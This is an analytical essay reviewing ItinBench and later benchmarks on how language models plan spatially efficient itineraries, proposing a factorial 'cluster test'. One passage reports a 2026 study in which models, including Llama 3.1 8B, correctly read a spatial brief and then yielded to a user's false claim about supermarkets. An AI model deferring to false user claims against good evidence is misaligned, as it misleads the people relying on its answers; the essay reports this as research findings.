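| Model | Task 1: all data, no route request | Task 2: all data, route request | Task 3: filtered data, clusters, route request | Task 4: search tools, clusters, route request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6 | 24.9 | 23.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral Large | 27.9 | 26.9 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4o | 38.0 | 28.5 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
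| o1 | 24.0 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 7.7 |

In Task 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro's plans had an excess distance of 25.2%. Wang and colleagues also wrote a greedy program that filters the places by preference and then arranges them by always choosing the smallest distance. Its plans had an excess distance of 9.2%. Two programs that searched more thoroughly found the shortest plan every time.

Most of the extra length came from putting sights on the wrong day. GPT-4o's single days in Task 1 were only 12.1% longer than necessary, but its whole plans were 38.0% longer. A day with four sights allows few possible orders, which helps explain the small excess within days. Grouping sights into days is the hard part, and a list of nearby places provides most of that grouping, so the clusters supply the information the models were missing.

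Wang and colleagues found that asking for good routes in Task 2 did not reduce the excess distance, but adding cluster text cut it from about 25% to about 15%. They argue that the text "bypasses genuine spatial reasoning" and makes the task a verbal one, because a program has already worked out which places are close and the model only has to notice which names share a label. They suggest that apparent spatial reasoning in current models relies more on processing text than on anything resembling human spatial cognition.

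### The itinerary with the harbour park

They support this with a plan that GPT-4o made in Task 4. On the first day, the traveller leaves a hotel on Rittenhouse Square, in the centre, for the Please Touch Museum, Shofuso and the zoo, all to the north-west. The day ends at Spruce Street Harbor Park, on the river at the opposite end of the centre. The second day returns to the streets a few hundred metres from that park. The whole plan was 25.6% longer than necessary and made twice as many cluster jumps as it needed.

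The first day's route is about 15 kilometres long, measured in straight lines. GPT-4o put the Franklin Institute, a science museum on the way from the zoo to the hotel, on the second day. Swapping it with the harbour park would have shortened the first day to about 10 kilometres without lengthening the second.

Wang and colleagues divide the planning into two steps, grouping neighbouring sights and then judging which groups are close to each other. GPT-4o did well at the first step, whose answer is in the cluster list, but failed at the second, where the list doesn't help. They conclude that it succeeded at the first step by reading the list rather than by reasoning about space.

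That is a reasonable reading of the mistake, but the same day also contains a success that they don't discuss. GPT-4o put the zoo on the same day as the Please Touch Museum and Shofuso, which are about a kilometre and a half away. The cluster list can't explain this, because the zoo had its own cluster and nothing in the list connected it to cluster 17. GPT-4o may have been lucky, compared the coordinates, or relied on text association, since people often mention all three places together with Fairmount Park. One itinerary is too little to tell how often GPT-4o gets this second step right.

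### Did the clusters shorten the routes?

By construction, the cluster lists let a model group sights without any spatial reasoning. The more interesting claim is about what models do without the lists. To support it, the results would have to show that the clusters caused the models' routes to improve and that the routes did not improve without them. There are problems with the evidence for both.

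Between Tasks 2 and 3, the researchers added the clusters and also removed every place that didn't fit the traveller's preferences. In Task 2, a model had to search 927 businesses for those that matched six to ten preferences while also planning a route. In Task 3, the search was already done. The share of plans that passed all the checks on preferences and missing or invented places rose from 4% to 52.5% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 66.7% for Mistral Large, so the filter clearly made the job much easier. A model with less to search may also plan better routes. To measure how much each change contributed, the experiment would also have needed to test filtered data without clusters and the whole dataset with clusters.

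The cluster jumps, again in percent, give some indirect evidence.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2 | 104.8 | 115.7 | 128.0 |
| Mistral Large | 113.1 | 115.9 | 104.3 | 112.5 |
| GPT-4o | 146.3 | 127.0 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| o1 | 128.2 | 49.0 | 6.9 | 7.2 |

If a model plans by reading the cluster list, it should stop jumping between clusters. GPT-4o's jumps fell by more than half when it was given the list, so it probably did use it. Mistral Large's jumps hardly changed, going from 115.9% to 104.3%, yet its excess distance fell from 26.9% to 16.8%. Mistral's routes therefore probably didn't get shorter because it kept clusters together. The shorter list of candidates seems the likelier cause.

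Extra cluster jumps are also a limited measure, because a route can jump between clusters often and still be short. The greedy program had 86.2% extra cluster jumps but an excess distance of only 9.2%. Two sights on either side of a cluster border may be closer to each other than to the rest of their own clusters.

### o1 improved without clusters

Asking for good routes without giving clusters lowered GPT-4o's excess distance from 38.0% to 28.5% and o1's from 24.0% to 9.1%, about the same as the greedy program's. Wang and colleagues write that the excess distance did not fall, which is right for Llama and Mistral but not for these two models. They note elsewhere that o1 gets down to 7 to 9% when the prompt asks it to optimize routes. Adding clusters and filtering the data then lowered o1's excess distance by only another 1.6 points.

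This result fits worst with the claim that models need proximity spelled out in text. o1 had the same data in Tasks 1 and 2, but it did not use the geography until the prompt mentioned routes. It then grouped and ordered the sights quite well on its own. Even its cluster jumps fell from 128.2% to 49.0%, although the prompt did not yet include any clusters.

This doesn't show that o1 has a map of Philadelphia, because the prompt included coordinates, which are easy to compare for sights within one city. The zoo is at about 39.97° north and 75.20° west and the harbour park at about 39.94° north and 75.14° west, so comparing a few digits is enough to separate them. The addresses help too, since 1800 Market Street in Philadelphia is at 18th Street. OpenAI does not publish o1's full working, so one can't check which of these it used, but exact or rough calculation is the obvious candidate.

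o1 also paid a price. The share of its plans that passed all the checks fell from 18% in Task 1 to 4% in Task 2. It may have had less attention left for the traveller's wishes, or it may have accepted a less suitable sight because it was nearer. The second possibility would flatter its route score.

Every task supplied latitudes and longitudes, so even a perfect score would mostly show that a model can calculate with numbers in its prompt, and would reveal little about the geography it learned in training. The place names were also real, so a model could use associations with neighbourhoods such as Old City. ItinBench can nearly rule out one of the four ways of answering a question about distance, recalling stored facts, but it can't distinguish the other three.

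### Llama and the limits of a hint

Llama 3.1 8B planned no better with clusters than without. Its excess distance was 24.9% in Task 2, 23.2% in Task 3 and 27.5% in Task 4, and its cluster jumps increased. If cluster text reduces the job to matching names under a heading, one would expect a small model to manage it too. The simplest explanation is that Llama struggled with the task as a whole, since in Task 3 it still invented places in 20.7% of its plans and left out information in 23.0%. Clusters given in text only help a model that can follow them through a long prompt, and that ability varies between models.

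Even with better data, improvement from the clusters would also not show that the model lacks a good spatial representation of Philadelphia. A model that had one would probably still plan better with a list of clusters computed from exact coordinates, because the list is more precise than the model's own layout and saves it work. A taxi driver planning a tour would be glad of such a list too, and nobody would infer that the driver doesn't know the city. To learn what a model relies on, one has to give it wrong or useless hints as well as correct ones.

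In Task 4, the description of the cluster tool also includes an instruction to preferably schedule places in the same cluster on the same day. The model therefore gets a planning instruction as well as information about nearness, and it could do better by following the instruction alone, without connecting the cluster labels to distance.

### How reliable are the numbers?

Wang and colleagues ran each setting once, using 100 requests for Tasks 1 and 2 and 300 for Tasks 3 and 4. The models' outputs are partly random, so a second run would give somewhat different numbers, and they didn't estimate how different. o1's drop of almost 15 points is most likely real. GPT-4o's 15.2% with ready-made clusters and 14.7% with tools are practically equal, as are Llama's results in Tasks 2 and 3.

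The daily distance scores leave out days with invented or missing places, and how often these occurred changed between the tasks. Mistral included at least one invented place in 52% of its plans in Task 2 and 11% in Task 3, while o1's share rose from 12% to 30%. The scores for the two tasks therefore cover somewhat different sets of days, and the remaining days may be easier or harder than the excluded ones.

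To check that the results weren't peculiar to Philadelphia, they repeated the four tasks with a smaller dataset from Santa Barbara in California, which has 100 attractions, 50 hotels and 200 restaurants. They used only Llama, Gemini and o1. The table reports these figures as the total distance gap, in percent:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 114.1 | 107.5 | 110.3 | 125.0 |
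| o1 | 130.5 | 45.7 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Gemini again has a figure only for Task 1, 125.5. These numbers don't resemble the distances for Philadelphia, where Llama's highest was 27.5%. They are much closer to the cluster jumps, where Llama had 99.2, 104.8, 115.7 and 128.0 and o1 had 128.2, 49.0, 6.9 and 7.2. They are almost certainly extra cluster jumps with the wrong label.

On that reading, the Santa Barbara run confirms that o1 groups sights much better when asked to, even without clusters, and that Llama doesn't. It leaves out Mistral and GPT-4o, the models whose routes got much shorter in Philadelphia when they were given clusters. The main evidence for the claim about cluster text therefore comes from Philadelphia alone.

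### Newer models on similar tasks

The models of 2024 are much weaker than those of late 2026, and o1's lead over the others was an early hint of that improvement. Three benchmarks from 2026 include later models, but none repeats ItinBench's comparison of prompts with and without cluster text.

The closest study is *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,150 requests for trips of two to seven days in ten Chinese cities. It measures excess distance on real roads and whether each sight is on the right day. For the second measure, it divides a sight's average distance from the other sights of its own day by its average distance from the sights of the nearest other day. A value of 3 means that the sight is, on average, three times as far from the other sights of its own day as from those of the nearest other day. The paper reports the value that the worst tenth of sights exceed.

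The experiment also included two planning programs for comparison. Both sort the sights into spatial clusters, assign one cluster to each day and then find the shortest route through that day's sights. Only Program A is allowed to exceed the budget. The table also shows how many sights a day each planner included, as a share of what travellers of that type usually visit. All models in the table answered directly, except in the second GPT-4o mini entry, where the model criticised and revised its own draft.

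| Planner | Excess distance (%) | Wrong-day score, worst tenth | Sights per day, share of usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5-chat | 9.1 | 3.4 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o mini, revising its draft | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| Program A | 9.7 | 1.8 | 0.76 |
| Program B | 6.6 | 1.5 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o mini, a lightweight model from 2024, has the lowest excess distance in the table because it included the fewest sights (last column), and short routes leave little room for mistakes. A round trip from a hotel to two sights is the same length in either order, so its excess distance is always zero. A low excess distance therefore means little unless the planners visit about the same number of sights.

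GPT-5-chat and Program B visit about the same number of sights. The program's routes were a little shorter relative to the best possible (6.6% against 9.1%), but the larger difference is in grouping, where the program scored 1.5 and GPT-5-chat 3.4. This resembles GPT-4o's mistake with the harbour park. The models order each day's sights reasonably well but put some on the wrong day. A program that computes clusters first mostly avoids this mistake.

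Newer models with tools did not obviously do better. Chen and colleagues also gave 250 of the requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on a model from the 4.6 generation. It kept to the budget far more often than the other models, but its excess distance was 28.3% and its wrong-day score was 3.0. They call this run preliminary. The task did not require the agent to use its tools for the geometry, so the result is better evidence of what it chose to work on than of what it could have computed.

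*LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models from spring 2026 could plan outings in an area of about 10 square kilometres. The models could use map tools and about 200,000 social-media posts and comments. On routing questions that needed only one lookup, GPT-5.4 got 95% right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got 100%. On the hardest routing questions, GPT-5.4 scored 29.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.1%.

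These low scores are weak evidence about spatial ability, because to pass, a plan needs the right places as well as the right order. A model that overlooks a post about a café with short-legged dogs fails however good its route is. Dong and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to incomplete searches, imprecise tool use and trouble combining conditions. In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found that leading agents struggle with multi-day trips, where time and money constrain the plan as well as distance.

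Results differ when the task is only to find a short route through given points. In the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) put the limit for models that solve such problems directly in text at about 20 variables. Beyond that, in one of the studies they review, simple rules of thumb beat every model on the travelling salesman problem. They also report that an open model with seven billion parameters, trained on seven kinds of optimization problem, came within 1 to 8% of the best solution without running any code.

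Models that can write programs do far better. *Transferable knowledge graphs with executable learned operators for algorithm design*, a paper from March 2026, compares two methods that use GPT-5.2 to design route-finding algorithms. On standard test problems with 52 and 100 cities, both methods came within about 0.03% of the shortest tour. With 1,002 cities, one method's tour was 9% longer than the shortest and the other's was 12% longer. All of these problems are larger than a Philadelphia holiday, which has at most 16 sights.

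Some benchmarks therefore forbid code. Jiang, Chen and colleagues do so in *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World*, which describes 43 kinds of optimization problem in words. Models can still do arithmetic without code, however. GPT-5.1 calculates distances from given coordinates almost perfectly without tools, so a current model would probably do well on ItinBench's Task 2 and gain little from the clusters.

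## A cluster test that separates the explanations

ItinBench doesn't show how the cluster lists affected the models, because Wang and colleagues added the lists and removed the unsuitable places in the same step. A better experiment would change one thing at a time and use trips simple enough that one can work out beforehand how well a planner would do if it used only the list, without any information about where the places are.

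### A hotel and four clusters

Suppose a traveller has two days in a city and wants to see eight sights, which form four clusters of two. Positions are in kilometres east and north of the hotel. Cluster A is at (6, 1), B at (6, −1), C at (−6, 1) and D at (−6, −1), so A and B are neighbours in the east, and C and D are neighbours in the west. To simplify the arithmetic, we treat both sights in a cluster as being at the same point. Each day the traveller leaves the hotel, visits two clusters and returns.

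Every cluster is √(6² + 1²), or 6.08 kilometres, from the hotel. A and B are 2 kilometres apart, so a day with both takes about 14.2 kilometres. A day with A and C has to cross the city and takes about 24.2. There are only three ways to pair the clusters:

| Pairing | Length of the trip | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 28.3 km | 0% |
| A with C, B with D | 48.3 km | 71% |
| A with D, B with C | 48.7 km | 72% |

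A planner could learn from a list which sights belong together without knowing where the clusters are. It would never split a cluster, but it would pick one of the three pairings at random, so its average excess distance would be about 47%.

A planner without the list divides the eight sights between the two days at random. Of the 35 possible divisions, three keep every cluster whole, 24 send the traveller to three clusters on each day (52.3 kilometres in total), and eight send the traveller to all four clusters on both days (56.3 kilometres). Even with the best order of stops within each day, the average excess is about 85%. The list alone cuts this to 47%, although the planner still has no information about the layout of the city. Anyone who looked only at route lengths could easily mistake this improvement for better spatial reasoning.

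The experiment therefore needs separate scores for keeping clusters whole and for pairing them. The within-cluster score is the share of clusters whose two sights fall on the same day, and random planning scores 43%. The between-cluster score is the share of trips with the best pairing among trips that keep every cluster whole, and guessing scores 33%. The planner that uses the list and guesses the rest scores 100% within clusters and 33% between them, while one that has the correct layout scores 100% on both.

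A model without a list may split clusters so often that few trips count towards the between-cluster score, so the experimenter should report how many trips the score is based on. Larger trips would also make lucky guesses rarer, because six clusters can be paired over three days in 15 ways, while four clusters can be paired over two days in only three.

### What to vary

The experimenter would look for real hotels and sights with roughly this layout, in many cities and facing in different directions, and have a program compute the length of every possible plan. The traveller's eight sights stay fixed, so a model cannot shorten its route by choosing convenient ones. Four things then vary:

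- Filtering: The prompt contains either just the eight sights, or those eight among 100 places, with stated preferences that only the eight satisfy.
- Cluster text: The prompt has no cluster list, the true list, a shuffled list that groups sights from different parts of the city, or the true list with the distances between clusters.
- Names: The sights have their real names or neutral labels such as "Sight 3".
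- Coordinates: The prompt gives latitudes and longitudes or leaves them out.

This factorial design has 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 conditions, and every trip goes through all of them. It includes the two combinations that ItinBench lacked, filtered data without clusters and the whole dataset with clusters.

The version of the test without coordinates also has to leave out addresses, since a street number can give away the location. In the version with masked names, a model could still recognise the city from its real coordinates. Adding the same number of degrees to every longitude prevents this and leaves all the distances unchanged. For example, adding thirty degrees would move Philadelphia's sights to the middle of the Atlantic.

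### What each way of answering predicts

The table shows what should happen without any cluster text if a model relied on only one of the four ways. "Right" means that the model groups the sights by east and west, and "chance" means that it does no better than random planning.

| Names and coordinates | Stored fact | Text association | Calculation from coordinates | Spatial representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
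| Real names, coordinates given | Right only where the model has read distances between these sights | Right for well-known neighbourhoods | Right | Right |
| Real names, coordinates withheld | Same as above | Same as above | Right only if the model recalls the coordinates well enough | Right |
| Masked names, coordinates given | Chance | Chance | Right | Right only if the model can lay out new points |
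| Masked names, coordinates withheld | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |

In the last row, the model has no basis for an answer. If it still beats chance, the prompt is leaking information, for example because the experimenter listed the sights from east to west.

The effect of the cluster text depends on whether the model's way of answering works in that row. These are the average excess distances for the four-cluster trip:

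| Cluster text | The model already has the right layout | The model has no layout and follows any list it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0% | 85% |
| True | 0% | 47% |
| True, with distances between clusters | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffled | 0% if it disregards the list | At least 71% |

The figure for the shuffled list assumes that each false cluster pairs one eastern sight with one western sight. A planner that visits both sights in a cluster on the same day therefore has to cross the city every day.

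Together, the tables give a prediction for every condition. For example, with masked names, coordinates and a true list, a model that relies on text association should average 47% and one that calculates should reach 0%. Real models will often fall in between, because they know some places better than others. Filtering should not matter in itself under any of the four ways. But a long list should hurt a model that calculates the most, because it has to compare many more pairs of coordinates when the list has 100 places.

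A spatial representation is the hardest explanation to isolate, because both it and calculation from recalled coordinates predict success when the model gets real names and no coordinates. As with Paris and Berlin, the experimenter can separately ask the model for the sights' coordinates. If these put a sight on the wrong side of the city but the model still plans the trip correctly, it probably didn't calculate from them.

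Text association is also a rival explanation here, but as Williams suggested, one can choose cases where it would lead to the wrong answer. Visitors' guides to Philadelphia often mention the Liberty Bell together with the steps of the Museum of Art, about three kilometres away. A model that relies on association should tend to put them on the same day even if each has a closer neighbour on the list.

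### When the text already contains the geometry

The list with distances mainly checks whether a model can follow a prompt and plan a simple trip. If a model fails with this list, its failures in the other conditions reveal little about geography. Success shows only that the model can use distances it is given. Several studies have put spatial relations into prompts in this way.

Schneider and O'Sullivan (2025), in *DistRAG*, stored the straight-line distances between Australian towns in a database and had a program copy the relevant ones into the prompt. They asked GPT-4 20 questions at each of three levels of difficulty. When asked how far one town is from another, GPT-4 alone had a root-mean-square error of about 318 kilometres. With the distances in the prompt, it made no errors. For questions about the distance from a town to its closest neighbour, the root-mean-square error fell from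 175 to 55 kilometres.

The hardest questions required naming a town as far from C as B is from A. The retrieved distances didn't help, and the typical error was about 9,100 kilometres with them and 6,400 without. Australia is only about 4,000 kilometres across, so the software that located the answers must have put some of them overseas, perhaps by confusing Newcastle in New South Wales with the English one. The size of these errors therefore means little, but the model did fail the questions. In another version, GPT-4 had to write a database query instead of reading distances. It answered none of the hard questions until Schneider and O'Sullivan gave it a template for the query, and then it answered all of them correctly. The database did the geometry, and GPT-4 only had to put the question into the right form.

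*Can Large Language Models Integrate Spatial Data?* (Han, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) examines in more detail the same change from working out geometry to reading the results. The researchers gave five models the coordinates of a sidewalk and a road in Bellevue, Washington, and asked whether the sidewalk runs alongside the road. Given only coordinates, or coordinates with verbal hints about what to look for, the models were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding two solved examples raised this to 57.5%. The researchers then used a program to compute the smallest angle between the two lines, the smallest distance between them and their overlap. With these numbers in the prompt, accuracy rose to as much as 98.4% for Qwen-plus and 97.4% for GPT-4o. A fixed rule with well-chosen thresholds for the same three numbers reached 99.0%.

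They also read 20 worked answers from each of three models. With only coordinates, the models named the right ideas, such as distance and alignment, but made mistakes in the geometry or skipped it. With the computed numbers, the models no longer had to work out the geometry and just checked whether the angle was under about ten degrees and the distance under about five metres.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, calculated precisely from the coordinates but drew bad conclusions, for example that a sidewalk couldn't belong to a road because its starting point was 23 metres west of the road's. In the trip test, a model may likewise calculate every distance correctly and still plan badly, so the experimenter should also ask some plain distance questions about the same sights.

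Both studies gave the models that had no help little or no room to write out their working. Schneider and O'Sullivan told GPT-4 to return only the distance or the name of the town, and Han and colleagues limited answers in their main comparison to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). A model can hardly calculate without writing out its working, so these limits probably inflated the gain from precomputed numbers. The trip test should let models show their working in every condition.

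Precomputed text can also make a language model seem to contribute more than it does. *ITINERA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that plans walks through Chinese cities. A program clusters and orders the candidate sights, and GPT-4 then picks from this ordered list and writes the itinerary. In Shanghai, the routes were 86 metres per sight longer than the shortest ones. Without the program, this excess rose to 243 metres, and the number of times a route crossed itself rose from 0.42 to 1.04. Replacing GPT-4 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed the excess, which was 91 metres. The good routes came from the program, but it supplies both the clusters and the order, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two matters more.

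*Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025) describes similarly mixed prompts for training a model on the travelling salesman problem. The prompts list each city's coordinates, its two nearest neighbours and the distances to them. A model that learns to find short tours from these prompts might be using the coordinates or mostly linking the listed neighbours. Giving the two kinds of information separately, as in the factorial design, would show which.

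### What a false list can show

A model that follows the shuffled list, which groups sights from opposite ends of the city, may still have a spatial representation and follow the prompt anyway. Its answer therefore doesn't show that it lacks one, even though one would expect a model with a good representation of the city to detect the false groups.

A September 2026 benchmark shows that some models readily abandon good evidence. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) tested 16 configurations of open models with up to 14 billion parameters. A program computed a short brief about the area within walking distance of a point in each of Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, including its population, buildings and shops. The models were told to rely on the brief and not contradict it. Each model answered two questions about the area, then a third that contained a false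 claim. For example, the Chicago brief lists no supermarket among 119 places, but the third question included praise for the area's supermarkets.

Llama 3.1 8B reported in its first two answers that there was no supermarket, then accepted the user's false claim that there were supermarkets in eight of ten runs. Across all models, resistance to the false claim was 65% of the maximum in Chicago, 43% in Paris and 14% in Hanoi. Resistance depended more on model family than on size. Gemma 3 12B scored 4 out of 30 and Gemma 4 12B about 23, although Gemma 3 read the Chicago brief accurately. A model can evidently read spatial information correctly and still abandon it when a user contradicts it.

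Perez's results don't carry over directly to the trip test, because those models had a true brief and a misleading user, while the trip test supplies a false list. They do show that the experimenter has to measure deference separately. The experimenter could adapt the prompts from *GeoContext* (2026), a test in which models guess where a photo was taken. One version of the prompt names a place near where the user took the photo. Another adds that this may be inaccurate and that the model should rely mainly on the image.

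The trip test could use the same kind of warning, saying that the cluster list may contain mistakes and should be checked against other knowledge. Suppose a model's excess distance is 5% without a list and 75% with a shuffled one. If the warning brings it back to about 5%, the model had the layout all along and was following the list. If it stays at 75%, the result is ambiguous, because the model may also be ignoring the warning. The 5% without a list is then better evidence of what the model can do.

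A model that loses track of a long list, as Llama 3.1 8B may have done in ItinBench, can also pass this condition, because it won't follow a false list either. The condition with masked names, no coordinates and a true list detects this failure, since a model that reads the list should keep nearly every cluster whole.

It could also help to mark answers as Perez did, by splitting them into single claims and recording whether each was true and whether it came from the brief or elsewhere. Claude Fable 5.1 did most of this work, after agreeing with a human on 85% of 2,203 claims. One could similarly mark the reasons a model gives for its plan by whether they came from the cluster list, the coordinates or memory. Those reasons may not match how the model chose the plan, so they can support the route scores but not replace them.

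### Labels that give away the answer

The four-cluster example above has a flaw. The best plan pairs A with B and C with D, which is also alphabetical order. A model that paired the clusters in that order without using the layout would get a perfect score.

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open models puzzles with several correct solutions, repeating each puzzle 32 times. The models kept returning the same solution, although they could usually find the others when an extra clue pointed to them. In one experiment, reversing the order in which the prompt introduced the possible values moved the answers by 38 to 42 percentage points towards the solution that came first in the new order. Reordering the values within the constraints had an effect of only 4 to 7 points.

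Unlike these puzzles, a trip usually has one best plan. But a model that can't tell the three pairings apart would probably pick one by its position in the list. The experimenter should therefore assign the labels at random for each trip and shuffle the order of clusters and sights. Pairing neighbours in the list is then right only a third of the time, like any other guess.

Cluster labels should also be meaningless, because a name like "Old City" would let the model use what it learned from text about that neighbourhood. *Enhancing Human Mobility Prediction with Spatially Aware LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested two models on predicting the next place a person would visit from combinations of distance, road distance and neighbourhood. Among the pairs of inputs, distance with road distance gave the fewest correct first guesses (19.4% for one model and 21.2% for the other). Neighbourhood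 membership apparently adds information that distance doesn't contain.

*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) compares versions of the same route problem, some about a trip between cities and others about the order of tasks at work, and finds that the presentation affects how well models do. The wording of the request should therefore stay the same in all 32 conditions. The paper also includes an inverted form, which asks for the largest total instead of the smallest and would make a good extra check here. A model asked for the longest trip that keeps the clusters whole should pair east with west. If it gives the same plan for both requests, it is probably following a habit.

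Famous sights complicate the test because nearly every guide to Philadelphia describes Independence Hall and the Liberty Bell as next to each other, so a model can group them without coordinates or a map. Masking the names removes this help. In trips with real names, the experimenter can compare famous sights with obscure ones, using the number of online reviews as a rough measure of fame. A model that relies on stored facts or text association should get much worse as the sights become more obscure. A spatial representation could also be less precise for obscure places, so a decline alone doesn't rule out a spatial representation.

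### How many trips and how many runs

Some trips are harder than others, and that variation can hide the effect of a cluster list. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving the same questions to both sides of a comparison and analysing the difference for each question. For the trip test, this means comparing each trip with the cluster list to the same trip without it, rather than comparing two averages. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference more when the paired results are more strongly correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 and the results vary equally in both conditions, pairing halves that variance.

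A test needs about 370 trips per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% level, a rise in a model's between-cluster score from 33% to 43% when it gets the coordinates. This assumes that the two conditions use different trips. If they use the same trips and the results have a correlation of 0.5, about 185 are enough. The 100 requests that ItinBench used for each of its first two tasks would be too few, since a score near 33% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Bigger effects need far fewer trips, and a few dozen would be enough to detect the pure cases in the tables, where one score is 33% and the other is close to 100%.

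Each trip also needs several runs, because the outcome of Perez's third question sometimes changed between runs of the same model with the same prompt. In Hanoi, Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode on rejected the false claim outright in two runs and accepted it completely in another. In an example from Miller where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, two runs per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. After about four runs, it is better to add trips. With 185 trips, 32 conditions and four runs, a model has to write about 24,000 plans.

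Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) to save runs, unless one wants to study the model at that setting. In one of his examples, a lower temperature removes the differences between runs but triples the smallest variance one can reach, because the model then answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly.

Repeated runs of one trip are not independent, and neither are rotated copies of the same layout, so they shouldn't count as separate trips. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the error margin was about three times as large when it accounted for the grouping as when it treated every question as independent.

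Thirty-two conditions also make 496 pairs to compare, and about 25 of these would look significant at the 5% level even if no factor had any effect. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across all pairs. The experimenter can also choose a few comparisons beforehand, such as giving versus withholding coordinates when the names are masked and there is no list, and treat the rest as exploratory. A statistical model fitted to all the data can estimate the difficulty of each trip along with the effects of the four factors. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of analysis for AI benchmarks.

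An easy safeguard is to run one condition twice and compare the results as if the conditions differed. The difference should be close to zero. If it is statistically significant, the error margins are too small, and an apparent effect of the cluster list could also be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, with two samples from the same model.

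## Replacing familiar places with masked, invented or newly taught ones

The cluster test used masked names as one of its four factors. Other experiments rely entirely on this idea, since a model can't recall anything about a place it has never encountered. Some mask or invent the names in the prompt while keeping the spatial facts the same, which tests what a model can do with facts it is given. Others train the model on new places and then ask about relations that the training text left out. Only this second method can show whether a model builds a lasting layout from scattered sentences.

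### A place called Kolombo

Botanists' notes often mention places that no gazetteer (a directory of place names and their coordinates) lists. In *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records*, Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026) wanted to locate such places from the notes attached to plant specimens in a New Zealand herbarium. To measure accuracy, they picked 365 places that a gazetteer does list, each mentioned in at least three notes, and treated their positions as unknown.

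In one test, GPT-5.1 received the notes and coordinates of specimens, with the name of the target place replaced by "Kolombo", and was told to use only this evidence. The notes for Kauangaroa, a small locality, described one specimen as "Near Fordell at Kolombo", a second as 1 kilometre east of Kolombo and a third as west of it. To locate Kolombo, the model has to reverse each direction, since Kolombo is west of a specimen found east of it.

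GPT-5.1's median error was 1.80 kilometres when the prompt asked for its reasoning. A program written for the task, which scores each candidate position by how well it fits all the notes, had a median error of 1.43 kilometres. GPT-5.1 made fewer very large errors, so its mean error was lower, at 5.89 kilometres against 8.95. For places whose notes gave only directions, GPT-5.1's median error was 1.41 kilometres and the program's was 5.25.

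The label "Kolombo" is not quite neutral, because some languages spell the Sri Lankan city of Colombo that way. But the association evidently didn't shift GPT-5.1's answers towards Sri Lanka. The model placed 363 of the 365 places within 161 kilometres of their true positions, and the other two look like errors in the data.

The masking is also incomplete because the prompt still names Fordell and the Whangaehu River, and the specimens' coordinates show which part of New Zealand the notes describe. A model that knows the area could work out that Kolombo must be Kauangaroa and use what it remembers. Fernando and colleagues told the model not to use prior knowledge, but it may not have followed that instruction. They report no run with the real names, which would have shown how much the names help.

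The Kauangaroa example also raises doubts about how much the directions mattered. GPT-5.1 answered 39.930° south and 175.267° east, which is the first specimen's position given to fewer decimals and is about a kilometre from the real place. This puts Kolombo 2 kilometres west of the second specimen, although the note gives the distance as 1 kilometre. A point 1 kilometre west of that specimen would have been only about 300 metres from Kauangaroa. Averaging the three specimens' coordinates and ignoring the words gives a point about 800 metres off, which is about as accurate as GPT-5.1's answer. Fernando and colleagues compared the model with two purpose-built programs but not with such an average. Collectors usually name places close to where they are standing, and "near" is by far the most common relation in the notes, so an average would probably score well on many of the 365 places.

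With a baseline like that, success on masked places would show that a model can reason over the relations it is given, but not that it has learned a map of the real world. The prompt contains everything the task requires, so a model that had never read about New Zealand could do equally well. Conversely, a model with an excellent internal map of New Zealand might still do badly on Kolombo if it is poor at combining written directions.

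### Matched real and invented worlds

A score on masked places is hard to interpret without a score on the same questions with real names. If the questions differ, one set may simply be harder. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of an earlier benchmark that compared real and invented texts using different questions for each.

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two worlds with the same structure, one with real names and one with invented names. They took about 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used a program to rename the people, places and organisations consistently. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, and a city always gets a name that suits a city. Language models then wrote more than 6,000 linked documents about the invented world, and the researchers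 made a second version of each with the real names restored, so the two versions differ only in their names.

They tested models on questions that combine facts from several documents and on finding a way from one page to another by following links. They call the difference in scores the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P_R − P_S

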